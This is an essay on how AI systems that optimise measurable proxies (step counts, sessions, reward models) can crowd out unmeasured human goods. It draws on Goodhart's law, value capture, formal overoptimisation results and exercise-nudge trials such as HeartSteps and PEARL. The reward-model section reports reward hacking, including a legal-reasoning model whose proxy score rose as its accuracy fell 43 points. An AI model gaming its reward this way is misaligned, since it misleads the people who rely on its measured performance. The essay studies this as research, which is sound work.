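# Measurable proxies and the promotion of human goods by AI systems

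## Human goods, their measures and the worry about AI

AI systems now coach exercise, teach languages, suggest what to read, choose which friends' posts people see and answer questions. They thereby promote things most people consider part of a good life, such as health, understanding and friendship. These are hard to measure, so companies tend to steer their systems by what software can count, such as steps, minutes of reading, comments and sessions. Whether this does any harm is partly an old question in political philosophy about whether institutions should promote the good life at all. It is also a question about what happens to a measure, and to the people who live by it, when someone tries to raise it.

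In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024), a philosopher at the University of Utah, describes how a relative planned a long European holiday with two old friends, John and Shelley. She looked forward to museums, operas and long dinners. John and Shelley wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. They refused to go to the opera because it offered too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not yet met the day's goal. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. They had a number for walking, but no "Artbit or Friendbit" to set against it. The anecdote is second-hand, Nguyen's explanation is a guess, and the story doesn't show how often such things happen. But it illustrates the worry, because a measured good took priority over two unmeasured ones and nobody seems to have chosen that order.

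### What a proxy registers

A human good is something that most people think makes a life better. A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of a good that is hard to measure. An unmeasured good is one that the proxy does not capture. It may be a separate good, like the opera, or part of the good that the proxy stands for.

Step counts illustrate the second case. A person who walks twice as far as last month has almost certainly moved more, and Nguyen grants that Fitbits seem to get people walking. But exercise has other rewards, such as his examples of the company of a team, the pleasure of skilled movement and the calm of paddling a canoe across a lake. An hour of canoeing adds almost no steps. Steps became the measure because manufacturers know how to build a watch that counts them but don't know how to build one that tracks spiritual renewal.

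Time spent reading has a different flaw as a measure, since it doesn't reflect the quality of the reading. Screen time has the same problem. Nguyen's rose one week because he was reading two translations of Kant on a tablet, according to *The Score*, a 99% Invisible podcast episode about his 2026 book of the same name. His nine-year-old might spend hours on junk videos or on learning about the origins of the world wars, and the device records minutes either way. Similarly, half an hour with a book open counts the same whether the reader worked through a hard page or dozed over it.

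A session count is the number of times a person opens an app or starts a conversation with an assistant. It carries some information about whether the person is being helped, because people return to what helps them. But they also return out of habit, or because the last answer was wrong. Some help also removes the need for more help. A pupil who finally understands fractions, for example, stops asking about them. In such cases the count falls as the good rises, which is a worse flaw in a proxy than being incomplete.

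This matters little to someone who occasionally checks a step count, but it matters more when a developer trains a system to increase a number, called the reward. If the reward is the session count, a benefit that leaves the count unchanged has no effect on what the system learns to do. Researchers have formal results on how much this can harm the unmeasured goods.

### Promoting goods without ranking lives

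One reply is that nobody, least of all a software company, should be promoting other people's good. Political philosophers have had this argument about the state. Mang's *Perfectionism, Political Justification, and Confucianism* defines perfectionism as the position that a state is entitled, or even obliged, to encourage worthwhile ideas of how to live and to discourage worthless ones. Perfectionists defend museum subsidies, nature conservation, free reading materials and lessons on the harm of drugs; despite the name, they rarely want perfect citizens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007), they share the belief that some things are good in themselves, whether or not anyone desires or enjoys them.

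The opposing view is state neutrality, which holds that the state should not take sides on what makes a life good. Mang sets out the usual argument for it. People can reasonably disagree about the good life, and the state owes each of them respect when it justifies its use of power. It therefore may not appeal to any one conception of the good, at least on constitutional matters and basic justice. Perfectionist policies make such an appeal, so the state may not adopt them. The claim about reasonable disagreement draws on John Rawls, who held that conscientious people will go on disagreeing because evidence conflicts, their experiences differ, and they weigh considerations differently even when they agree on which are relevant.

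Gerald Gaus, another defender of neutrality, argued that people who share a value can still rank it differently against other values. For example, two people can both value health but disagree about whether the pleasure of smoking is worth the damage. On Gaus's view, a shared value is therefore not enough to justify a policy against smoking.

Moderate perfectionism aims to promote goods without taking sides in that dispute. Mang (2013), in *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism*, credits Joseph Chan with first proposing it as a distinct political principle, in 2000. On this view, the state may support many valuable ways of life without relying on a comprehensive doctrine, which is a systematic account of what matters in all of life, such as a religion or Aristotle's ethics. Its means must also be non-coercive, so it could give a gallery a grant but not make people attend, though Mang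 concedes that the taxes behind the grant are indirectly coercive. The goods include what Chan calls prudential goods, such as friendship and aesthetic experience, and agency goods, such as courage and practical wisdom.

In his later work on Confucianism, Chan says policymakers should argue for particular values "in terms that do not require prior acceptance of Confucianism", rather than present Confucianism as "a complete and packaged conception" and ask citizens to accept whatever follows from it (quoted in Wall 2014, *Review of Chan, Confucian Perfectionism*).

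Mang describes the judgements that such a state may use. They must be "piecemeal, widely accepted, and not highly controversial", and his examples are that deep personal relations, aesthetic experience and courage each contribute to a good life. Popularity alone is not enough, and a widely shared racist belief does not qualify because it is false. Mang's 2013 article limits the claim slightly, to "most, if not all, people", which allows for exceptions such as a contented hermit. Support based on these judgements promotes goods one at a time, each on its own grounds, without ranking them in a controversial way. There may be no correct ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that friendship and understanding may not be comparable in a way that would let anyone rank a life rich in one against a life rich in the other.

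Chan and Mang wrote about states, but their approach has a clear appeal for AI systems too. A single assistant talks to Catholics, Confucians, hedonists and people who have never thought about what makes a life good, and working from any one doctrine would affront most of them. A strictly neutral system could still do what each user asks. But many systems also act unasked, as when they choose which post comes first or when to send a reminder, and those choices require some idea of what is good for people. The idea that friendship is good for most people seems about as inoffensive as any. An AI system may even have an advantage over a state, because it could ask each person what they want. A state can seldom make fine distinctions between citizens, so even a hermit has to help pay for the community centre.

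Inoffensive judgements about what is good give little guidance. Wall, himself a perfectionist, worries that Chan's values, once detached from the doctrine behind them, "lack sufficient content to guide political action". This objection seems debatable for legislatures, which can argue over what a value requires, but it is stronger for software. Software cannot use the judgement that friendship is good to choose between two notifications, but it can use a count of comments. So a proxy is likely to settle what moderate perfectionism deliberately leaves open, and the software then adopts any ranking implicit in the proxy.

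### Goodhart's law

By the 1970s, economists had noticed trouble with filling gaps this way. Central banks had begun to set targets for money supply growth to control inflation, and each chose the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, had helped build confidence in that relationship. Hartmann, Huang and Schoenmaker (2018) recall in *The Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* that he and Andrew Crockett found it fairly stable in a 1970 paper. By 1975 many such relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets.

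At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He writes that he meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on some limited observation and no deeper analysis. The best-known version is Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

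*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) illustrates the mechanism with an example about wedding rings. Suppose that ring sales predict births a year or so later, because couples buy rings, marry and have children. If a government restricts ring sales to reduce births, couples marry without rings or have children without marrying, and the correlation disappears. It depended on how people behaved when nobody was interfering with ring sales.

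The British monetary record is less clear evidence for Goodhart's law than the law's fame suggests. J. S. Fforde, an adviser to the governor of the Bank of England, reviewed it in a 1982 conference paper, *Setting monetary objectives*. The equations linking incomes to M3, a broad measure of money, became useless after 1971, when the authorities dropped direct controls on credit and the main banks dropped their agreement on interest rates. Britain did not publish a target for M3 until 1976. The link failed again in 1980 under a strict public target, but the government had also just abolished exchange controls. Fforde attributes much of the trouble to structural change in banking, and it is hard to say how much the targets added. The law is best read as a tendency for a measure to track its good less well once someone makes it a target. How far the measure departs from the good depends on how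 hard the system or institution pursues the target, which one can call Goodhart pressure.

The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar and gloomier conclusion about social indicators in the same decade. He argued that the more a society relies on an indicator to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. One of his examples was a school experiment in Texarkana that paid outside contractors according to pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the test. For human goods, the distortion of the activity matters most. The pupils in Texarkana lost lessons, whereas a central bank that can no longer trust M3 has lost only a way to measure the money supply.

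### Value capture

People can game a measure, changing their behaviour to score well on it, without coming to believe in it. 99% Invisible reports an example from Nguyen, who admits that he got it from the television series *The Wire*. Police officers under pressure to close cases may talk victims out of filing a report, or hand out speeding tickets, each of which counts as a case opened and closed at once. An officer can do this without changing his values or coming to think that speeding tickets are what policing is for.

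Value capture changes what a person or group values. Nguyen gives three conditions for it: their values are rich, subtle or still developing; their surroundings present them with a simplified, explicit version of some value, typically a number; and that version, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life. *Value capture*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the forum's points system, karma, to distinguish this from optimising a proxy. A writer who wants to write good posts and pursues karma as a convenient but flawed sign of quality is optimising a proxy. Value capture sets in when the writer starts to want karma for its own sake.

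Nguyen's main evidence comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied the law school rankings in *US News & World Report*. Most schools gave up distinctive missions, such as serving poor communities nearby, because a fall in the rankings lost them donations and applicants. Nguyen reads this as a case of bad incentives, which could arise even if the administrators' own values never changed. By contrast, most prospective students in the online discussions that Espeland and Sauder followed seemed to care about the ranking directly and to take for granted that the point was to get into the "best" school. This evidence is suggestive rather than decisive, since employers care about rankings too and forum posts don't reliably show whether students value a high ranking for itself or for their careers. The United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by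 quality of life, is a clearer case. Governments became intensely interested in their position, although the Index's makers published it with a long report on how crude it was and no concrete reward depended on the score.

Capture can also be hard for people to notice in themselves. Nguyen describes a scholar who would still say that she cares about truth and understanding, but who judges each article by its citations. Her stated values have not changed, so a survey of them would not reveal the problem.

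Not every use of a number is a case of capture. In what Nguyen calls the controlled use of a proxy, a person aims for a daily step count but asks every few months whether her body works better and whether she is any happier. If not, she drops the step count and tries something else. Capture is also often voluntary. People buy Fitbits hoping that the number will come to motivate them. Nguyen's objection is that the values they end up with no longer fit their own lives.

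An AI system can make a proxy track the good less closely, and a user can come to want the proxy itself. Either can happen without the other. A walker captured by a step count may still have an accurate count, and a user whom no score has ever moved may still get worse recommendations because a developer rewarded clicks. When both happen together, the user's capture can hide the proxy's failure, because captured users who are asked whether the product is helping them will say yes if their count went up.

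How much of this happens in practice has to be established case by case, by asking three questions. First, does measurability bias which goods AI systems promote, so that walking gets support and opera does not because only walking has a ready measure? Second, does piecemeal support stay piecemeal, or do separate numbers for separate goods become the kind of ranking that Chan and Mang set out to avoid? The third question concerns nudges, which are prompts or changes of presentation that steer a choice without forbidding or pricing any option. Does a system that relies on them still help people towards goods they recognise, or has it become paternalistic, steering them for their own good according to the promoter's judgement instead of theirs?

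## What happens to unmeasured goods when a proxy is maximised

An app that pushes up someone's step count will crowd out trips to the opera if the two compete for something scarce, such as free evenings, and the push goes on for long enough. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) states this idea as a theorem.

In this model, the state of the world is a list of numbers, s, with one number for each feature that a person cares about, such as how much she walks, how often she sees friends and how many hours of music she hears. True utility, u(s), is how good the whole state is for her, and it rises when any feature rises. The proxy, û, depends on only some of the features. The rest are called "unmentioned" features and correspond to unmeasured goods. Because time and money are scarce, only states with c(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where c(s) is a cost function that rises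 with every feature. Each feature i also has a lower bound bᵢ, since quantities such as hours of music can't be negative.

The theorem is that if a system maximises the proxy completely and the state settles down, every feature the proxy leaves out ends at its lower bound. To see why, suppose the state has settled and the person still spends one evening a week with friends. Cancelling that evening would leave the proxy unchanged, because friendship isn't part of it, and would free time for a little more walking, which would raise the proxy. So the proxy was not at its maximum. The argument works for any method of optimisation, and for a proxy that covers nine goods out of ten as well as for one that covers a single good.

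Maximising a proxy that omits some features need not be disastrous, since those features might be trivial. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate how it can be, using a made-up content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. An even split gives 5 of each and a utility of 20. If the designers optimise only revenue and engagement quality, they end with about 7.07 of each, nothing of the other two, and a utility of about 14.1. With every pair of attributes they tried as a proxy, utility eventually fell below its starting level.

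### One measured good and one unmeasured good

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a smaller example with two goods, happiness (x) and beauty (y), where true utility is x + y. Neither good can fall below zero, and the limit on resources is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so each further unit of a good takes twice as many resources as the one before. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a utility of 6.64. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone.

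Suppose the world starts at (3, 3), with a utility of 6. This uses only 16 of the 20 units of resources, so a system can raise x to about 3.58 without reducing y. Utility rises to 6.58, which is nearly the best possible. After that, x can rise only if y falls. At (4, 2) utility is back to 6, and each further small increase in x lowers y by about four times as much. Near the end, it lowers y by nineteen times as much. The proxy rises throughout, but the system finishes at about (4.25, 0), with a utility of 4.25.

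If the starting point is (2, 2) instead, utility begins at 4, rises to 6 at (4, 2) and then falls to the same 4.25, so complete maximisation leaves it slightly higher than at the start.

Neth therefore separates two losses. Ideal proxy loss compares the end state with the best possible one, and here it is about 2.40 from either start. Measuring beauty as well is worthwhile if doing so would lose less value than that. Actual proxy loss compares the end state with the start. It is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25, a small gain, from (2, 2). For human goods, this suggests that people whose lives are already fairly well rounded have the most to lose from an app that maximises a single measure. Someone who neither walks nor sees anyone may end up better off even if the app maximises only steps.

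### When maximising a proxy does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a general condition for harm, which Neth calls Compactness. It requires that for every number r, the set of states with u(s) ≥ r and c(s) ≤ 0 is compact, that is, closed and bounded. Loosely, if you change the world far enough in any direction, the result is either infeasible or worse than r. Given Compactness, they prove that maximising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given level, provided that the lower bound of some feature the proxy omits is low enough.

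Neth objects that Compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because of the proviso about lower bounds. The two-good example satisfies Compactness, yet the push from (2, 2) ends in a small gain because beauty cannot fall below zero. It is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a floor, meaning a limit to how bad things can get. An S-shaped curve can squeeze x + y into the range between 0 and 1 without changing the order of the states. Compactness then fails, but the push from (3, 3) is as harmful as before. Both objections seem right, and the first matters more for human goods, since most of them have an obvious floor.

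His replacements are simpler. Minimal Balance holds if every possible state s that maximises u has some unmentioned feature k with sₖ > bₖ. That is, the best state includes at least a little of something the proxy leaves out. By the theorem, maximising the proxy then never leads to the best state. Actual Balance compares states with the starting point, s⁰. It holds if some unmentioned feature k is above its lower bound in s⁰, and u(s⁰) > u(s) for every possible state s in which sₖ = bₖ. Maximising the proxy completely then leaves things worse than they were. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from both starting points. Actual Balance fails at (2, 2) but holds at (3, 3), because no possible state without beauty has a utility above 4.25.

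The new conditions also assume less about value. Compactness requires numerical utilities, whereas Neth shows that Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, which can be incomplete. This suits moderate perfectionism, because someone who declines to rank friendship against understanding can still judge that her present life is better than any life open to her without friendship. That judgement is enough to establish Actual Balance for any proxy that omits friendship. The argument fails for someone who would reject the judgement, such as a contented hermit.

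These results describe the end point of complete maximisation, without showing how long it takes to reach. An app that sends three reminders a day stops far short of it. The model also assumes that the system controls every feature of the world, while a real system affects only a few. Its cost function rises with every feature, which excludes cases where one good makes another easier to obtain. For example, a friend who likes walking makes it easier to walk more, so maximising steps might protect that friendship. The model fits best where goods compete for the same hours, much as employees with several tasks neglect the ones that don't affect their pay.

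### Selecting for errors

A proxy can also mislead without diverting any resources, because it contains errors. Suppose a system chooses among many candidates, such as articles to recommend, by a score M = G + ξ, where G is the good and ξ is the error. The top scorers will include good candidates and candidates whose scores were inflated by error. Which kind dominates depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. It falls very fast under a normal distribution (a light tail) but slowly under a power law (a heavy tail), so enormous errors occasionally occur under a power law.

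El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out several cases in which the error is independent of the good:

| The good | The error | As selection becomes stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The good keeps rising, though the score predicts less and less among top scorers |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The good rises, then levels off |
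| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | The good rises, then falls back to its average without selection |
| Power law | Power law, thinner tail | The score becomes an excellent guide |
| Power law | Power law, thicker tail | Among top scorers, higher scores go with less of the good |

When a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a candidate with an extreme score is almost always an ordinary one with a huge error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of the good and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected good approaches what random selection would give as selection on the proxy becomes stricter. If the error's tail is light enough and the good has no upper limit, the expected good rises without limit.

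El-Mhamdi and Hoang also offer a rule of thumb for the dangerous cases, which is to select no smaller a share of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between the score and the good. At a correlation of 0.9, the limit is roughly the top half. Safely taking the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is too strict as a general guide. In one of their own examples, with power laws on both sides, the trouble started only at about one candidate in four million, while the rule's limit was about one in 256.

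Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped it in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. Selection still helped when the good and the error were both normally distributed and the good varied more than the error. But in an example where large, heavy-tailed errors went with small amounts of the good, selection drove the good to its minimum. Selection can fail even with light tails, as in a case Kwa and colleagues describe where only middling candidates have any error. The highest scores then go to middling candidates whose errors raised their scores, so strict selection doesn't increase the good.

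Neth's example with two goods is a starker case of the same problem. G is x + y, where y is beauty, and M is x, so the error is −y. This error is never positive and has no heavy tail, but it is greatest when no beauty is left. A proxy that omits a competing good therefore has an error that depends on G, and reassuring results about light-tailed, independent errors don't apply to it.

Feedback from users can create such errors too. El-Mhamdi and Hoang built a toy simulation of a recommender whose designers underestimate how much its recommendations change a user's tastes. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction, which would have reassured most product teams. But the algorithm that scored highest on the measure, with 61,099, scored only 986 on real satisfaction, where the best available algorithm would have scored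 56,539.

### Reward models since 2022

Developers of chat assistants ran into this problem with reward models, which predict which of two answers people will prefer and so serve as a proxy for what people want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effects of optimising this proxy. Because human judgements are expensive, they used one large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. They then optimised against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.

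The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. When the method was to pick the best of n answers, the gain in gold score followed d(α − βd), where α and β are constants and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the system's behaviour has moved from where it began. The gain therefore peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more data delayed the fall. Penalising movement away from the starting behaviour had much the same effect as stopping the optimisation early.

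According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), one of the 2022 formulas also fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons between answers and K is the permitted KL divergence. More optimisation therefore helps only until K reaches about log M. More data also improves the gain very slowly. Taken literally, the formula implies that doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would require a trillion comparisons. The study again used a large reward model to define true quality, so the result has yet to be tested against human judgements.

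Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. If the errors were independent of the answers' true quality, strong optimisation should have helped, yet Gao's gold scores fell. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on true quality, as one would expect if reward models omit things that people care about.

The rise and fall is not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that scores every answer too high by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so optimising it does no harm. The paper also lists other patterns that researchers have derived, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery.

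Two results from October 2026 show different kinds of failure. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a model trained for legal reasoning. As its proxy reward rose, its answers became longer, with more citations and legal jargon, but its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. It failed 141 questions it had previously got right, and got right only 4 it had previously failed. *CriticHack* (2026) studies simulated robots with a visual reward. Their success rate at the task rose while one specific kind of failure became more common. The usual test for overoptimisation looks for a fall in overall performance, so it would not have detected this. The second case is more worrying for human goods, because a product can improve on its main measure, and even on an accurate check of that measure, while some other good declines.

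### Changing the proxy, adding proxies and stopping early

One remedy is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of a feature as the extra utility it yields per extra unit of resources. Utility rises if the proxy always consists of the most sensitive features, the system wastes nothing, and it moves slowly enough for people to update the proxy. In the two-good example, this means switching from x to y once x has overtaken y. Neth replies that the procedure requires measuring every feature and its effect on true utility, and anyone who could do that would not need a proxy. An easier alternative is to retrain reward models repeatedly on fresh human feedback. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows overoptimisation, but with diminishing gains.

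Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider holding the unmentioned features fixed. This works well in the example, where holding y at 3 stops the push from (3, 3) at a utility of 6.58, against a possible 6.64. Neth points out that it is hard to hold something fixed without measuring it. Rough protection is still sometimes possible. For example, an app can stay silent in the evenings without measuring what a dinner with friends is worth.

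Averaging many measures of the same thing reduces noise, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call this a promising direction for research. Aouad and colleagues note that combining reward models can reduce overoptimisation. But ten measures of walking still leave opera unmeasured. Only adding a measure of a different good reduces the number of unmeasured goods, and the theorem still applies to those that remain. Combining measures of different goods into one score also requires giving each a weight.

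The remaining option is to stop early. Neth calls this "chill optimization", which means building the best proxy available, optimising for it until things get worse, and then trying a better one. It resembles what Nguyen calls the controlled use of a proxy. It requires only noticing whether true utility is going up or down, not measuring it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives some theoretical support from a more extreme setting. It proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system with a fixed proxy for outcomes tends towards catastrophe, while limiting its capabilities by the right amount produces valuable results.

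It is hard to know how far to optimise a proxy. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Aouad and colleagues partly answer this for reward models with a formula for how the permitted divergence should grow with the data, but they could check it against a gold score, and friendship has no such score. Stopping early does not strictly require a forecast, though, as long as someone notices the decline soon after it starts.

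Losses can begin very early in training. In *Better Call Reward*, accuracy on a smaller test set had already dropped from 50 to 33 per cent between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run. The researchers could detect this drop because legal questions have correct answers. Losses of friendship or understanding may take months to appear, and Neth adds that their cause may be unclear even then. If a man sees less of his friends after he starts counting steps, but he also changed jobs that month, nobody can tell from his step count which change was responsible.

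## Step counts and the good of physical activity

HeartSteps is a phone app that encourages people to walk. Its designers first trained it to increase step counts. In 2026 several of the same researchers designed a new trial in which the app tries to improve how people feel about exercise instead. Steps ought to be one of the better proxies for a human good, since a cheap device can count them all day and large studies link them to health. The rest of this section is about why the researchers changed the target and what they lost by changing it.

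### How HeartSteps decides when to send a prompt

*Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of the app for people with mildly raised blood pressure. Each user wears a Fitbit and has the app for about three months. At five times a day chosen by the user, an algorithm decides whether to suggest an activity suited to the moment. Its reward is the logarithm of the user's steps over the next 30 minutes. Going from 100 steps to 200 therefore raises the reward as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so a short walk by someone who would otherwise have sat still counts for more than the same number of steps added to a long walk.

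At each decision time the algorithm checks whether the user is available, and it sends nothing to someone who seems to be driving. It then estimates Δ, the amount by which a suggestion would raise the reward in the user's present situation. The estimate depends on where she is, how variable her steps have been at that time of day, how much she uses the app and how many prompts she has had lately. Since nobody knows Δ exactly, the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over it. The distribution starts from an earlier trial with 37 people, and the algorithm updates it every night using her own responses. It sends a suggestion with probability

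P(send) = Pr(Δ > η(x)),

where η(x) is the future reward that one more prompt is likely to cost. This method is a form of Thompson sampling. The algorithm usually sends a suggestion when it is confident that the benefit exceeds the cost, and does so about half the time when it can't tell. The designers kept the probability between 0.1 and 0.8, so that the algorithm would go on trying both options and learning from them.

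HeartSteps accounts for fatigue through η(x), an estimate of how much another prompt would reduce later rewards. It does this because suggestions in the earlier trial had less effect the longer people had been taking part. The estimate depends on x, a running total of prompts that the designers call the dosage. At each decision time, the algorithm multiplies the dosage by 0.95 and adds 1 if a prompt has gone out since the previous decision, so the weight of any one prompt halves in a little under three days. Because η(x) covers only lost rewards, a user's annoyance with the prompts matters only if it reduces later steps.

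In simulations based on the earlier trial, this algorithm earned more reward for 29 of the 37 simulated users than a simpler one that accounted only for the next half hour, though the two algorithms also differed in other ways. The designers then tried it on eight people. Seven of them walked more in the half hour after each decision time than they had in their first week, before the suggestions began, and the average rise across all eight was 125 steps. This test had no control group, so some of that rise could have come from the weather or from the enthusiasm of people who had just joined a study.

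In the pilot, the algorithm also reacted slowly to fatigue. One user who had responded well began responding less around 10 July, but the algorithm did not start sending fewer suggestions until about 16 July. For another user, the estimated benefit of a suggestion fell below zero, but the algorithm still sent suggestions with a probability of 0.2 to 0.4. Liao and colleagues were revising the algorithm in response.

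*Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) raises a different doubt, which is whether an algorithm that appears to have learned a user's habits has really done so. The algorithm's choices are partly random, so a chart that seems to show learning may reflect only luck. Using data from 91 HeartSteps users, the researchers test for this by rerunning the algorithm on simulated users who have no such habits and seeing how often equally striking charts appear.

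A reward that covers only half an hour also leaves out any later change in how much someone walks. If a suggestion gets her to walk at lunchtime and she then skips her evening walk, the reward goes up even though she has walked no further that day.

### The PEARL trial

Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026) measured steps over whole days in a much larger trial, *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)*. They enrolled 13,463 Fitbit users and randomly assigned them to four groups. The first group got no nudges, and the second got nudges with random content at random times. For the third, fixed rules chose the nudges based on a survey about each person's capability, opportunity and motivation to exercise. For the fourth, a learning algorithm chose the content and timing.

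After one month, the learning group had raised its daily steps by 296 more than the control group, 218 more than the random group and 238 more than the fixed-rule group. Random and fixed-rule nudges therefore added only about 78 and 58 steps over no nudges, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the learning. After two months, the lead over the control group had fallen to 210 steps. Some of the decline may be chance, but it fits the HeartSteps finding that prompts became less effective over time. The effect is of the same order as the 179 extra daily steps in one group of users of *NudgeRank* (2024), another system for sending health nudges.

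These averages cover 7,711 people, or 57 per cent of those who enrolled. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start of a trial, but the people left in the analysis may differ between groups. If nudges drove away the people they irritated, the learning group's average would overstate the algorithm's benefit. As a rough check, if the missing 43 per cent were spread evenly across the groups and gained nothing, the average gain for everyone who enrolled would be about 120 steps at two months. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that keeping people involved over the long term "remains a challenge". The risk of losing participants also limits what such systems can learn. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that an algorithm can't experiment freely on people who may remove the app after a badly timed prompt.

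The sample was also unusual, since 86 per cent of those analysed were women and all had been using Fitbits. People who have never wanted a step counter might well respond less.

### What 200 steps are worth

Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Daily steps and health outcomes in adults*, pooled the evidence on steps and disease from studies that followed people over time. They found that people who took 7,000 steps a day had a 47 per cent lower risk of death from any cause than people who took 2,000. The 7,000-step group also had a lower risk of dementia (38 per cent), cardiovascular disease (25 per cent), depressive symptoms (22 per cent) and type 2 diabetes (14 per cent). Ding and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate for most outcomes.

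PEARL's 210 steps cover about 4 per cent of the distance from 2,000 to 7,000. If every step in that range reduced risk by the same proportion, 210 extra steps would reduce the risk of death by about 2.6 per cent and the risk of type 2 diabetes by about 0.6 per cent. Both figures are probably too high. People who are already ill tend to walk less, so illness may cause part of the difference in walking rather than result from it. People would also have to keep up the extra steps for years to benefit, whereas the trial's main result comes from its second month. An outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre suggested that people could benefit from an extra 1,000 steps a day, which is nearly five times PEARL's effect.

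Still, automated nudges cost almost nothing to send, so even a very small gain per person could add up to a substantial benefit across millions of users, provided the nudges do no harm.

Ding and colleagues found that, for death from any cause, cardiovascular disease, dementia and falls, the benefit of extra steps starts to shrink at around 5,000 to 7,000 steps a day. For cancer, diabetes and depressive symptoms, the benefit rose linearly with step count. The University of Sydney's *Rethink the 10000 a day step goal study suggests* (2025) describes the extra benefit beyond 7,000 steps as modest for most outcomes. A reward based on steps keeps rising at the same rate unless someone designs it otherwise. A system that pushes a person from 9,000 steps to 12,000 therefore gains reward, while the person gains little health and gives up half an hour she could have spent on something else. The logarithm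 in HeartSteps doesn't solve this, because it shrinks the reward for extra steps only within each half hour, regardless of how far the user has already walked that day.

The pooled studies mostly followed generally healthy people, so their results do not easily apply to people with chronic conditions. This is a problem for the HeartSteps researchers, whose next trial is for patients in cardiac rehabilitation.

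### Making a feeling the reward

Liu, Cho and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* why the algorithm in the ADAPT trial will not be rewarded for steps. Apps can raise activity for a while without helping people to keep it up. Earlier studies had found that people who felt more positive about being active tended to be more active later. So the designers used a weekly report of how activity feels as the reward, based on 12 questions of the kind that ask whether exercise feels terrible or wonderful.

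The designers' main argument for rewarding enjoyment is that it predicts future activity, so their reward is partly a proxy for future steps. Enjoyment is also one of the benefits of exercise that a step count leaves out, so rewarding it looks like a move from the proxy towards the good.

The designers plan to enrol 150 patients for about 36 weeks, with the algorithm choosing activity suggestions for about half of them. It decides twice a day from Monday to Saturday, or twelve times for each weekly reward. HeartSteps yields up to 450 decisions per user in 90 days, each with its own reward half an hour later. ADAPT yields about as many decisions per patient, 432, but at most 36 rewards. If a patient reports a good week, the reward doesn't directly show which decisions helped, such as sending a suggestion on Tuesday morning or sending none on Thursday afternoon. The designers therefore divide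 the weekly reward among the twelve decisions, using data the app collects during the week, including the patient's steps in the four hours after each decision and her daily answer about how she expects her next activity to feel.

Patients will also miss surveys, and in some weeks the app will ask only three questions instead of twelve. To fill the gaps, the algorithm keeps a large set of guesses about how the patient feels about activity and gives more weight to those that fit its observations, which include step counts. In a week without a survey, the reward for "how activity feels" is therefore an estimate based partly on steps, the old proxy. The model also assumes that a missed survey reflects how useful the patient finds the app and gives no further information about how she feels about exercise. This would be wrong for someone who stopped answering because she had come to dread exercise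 and didn't want to report it.

The designers separate the benefit of a suggestion from its burden:

- **Benefit:** a suggestion may make the patient more active and lead her to expect activity to feel better, which improves her report at the end of that week.
- **Burden:** too many suggestions may make the app seem less useful. This makes her less responsive the following week, and so lowers the report after that.

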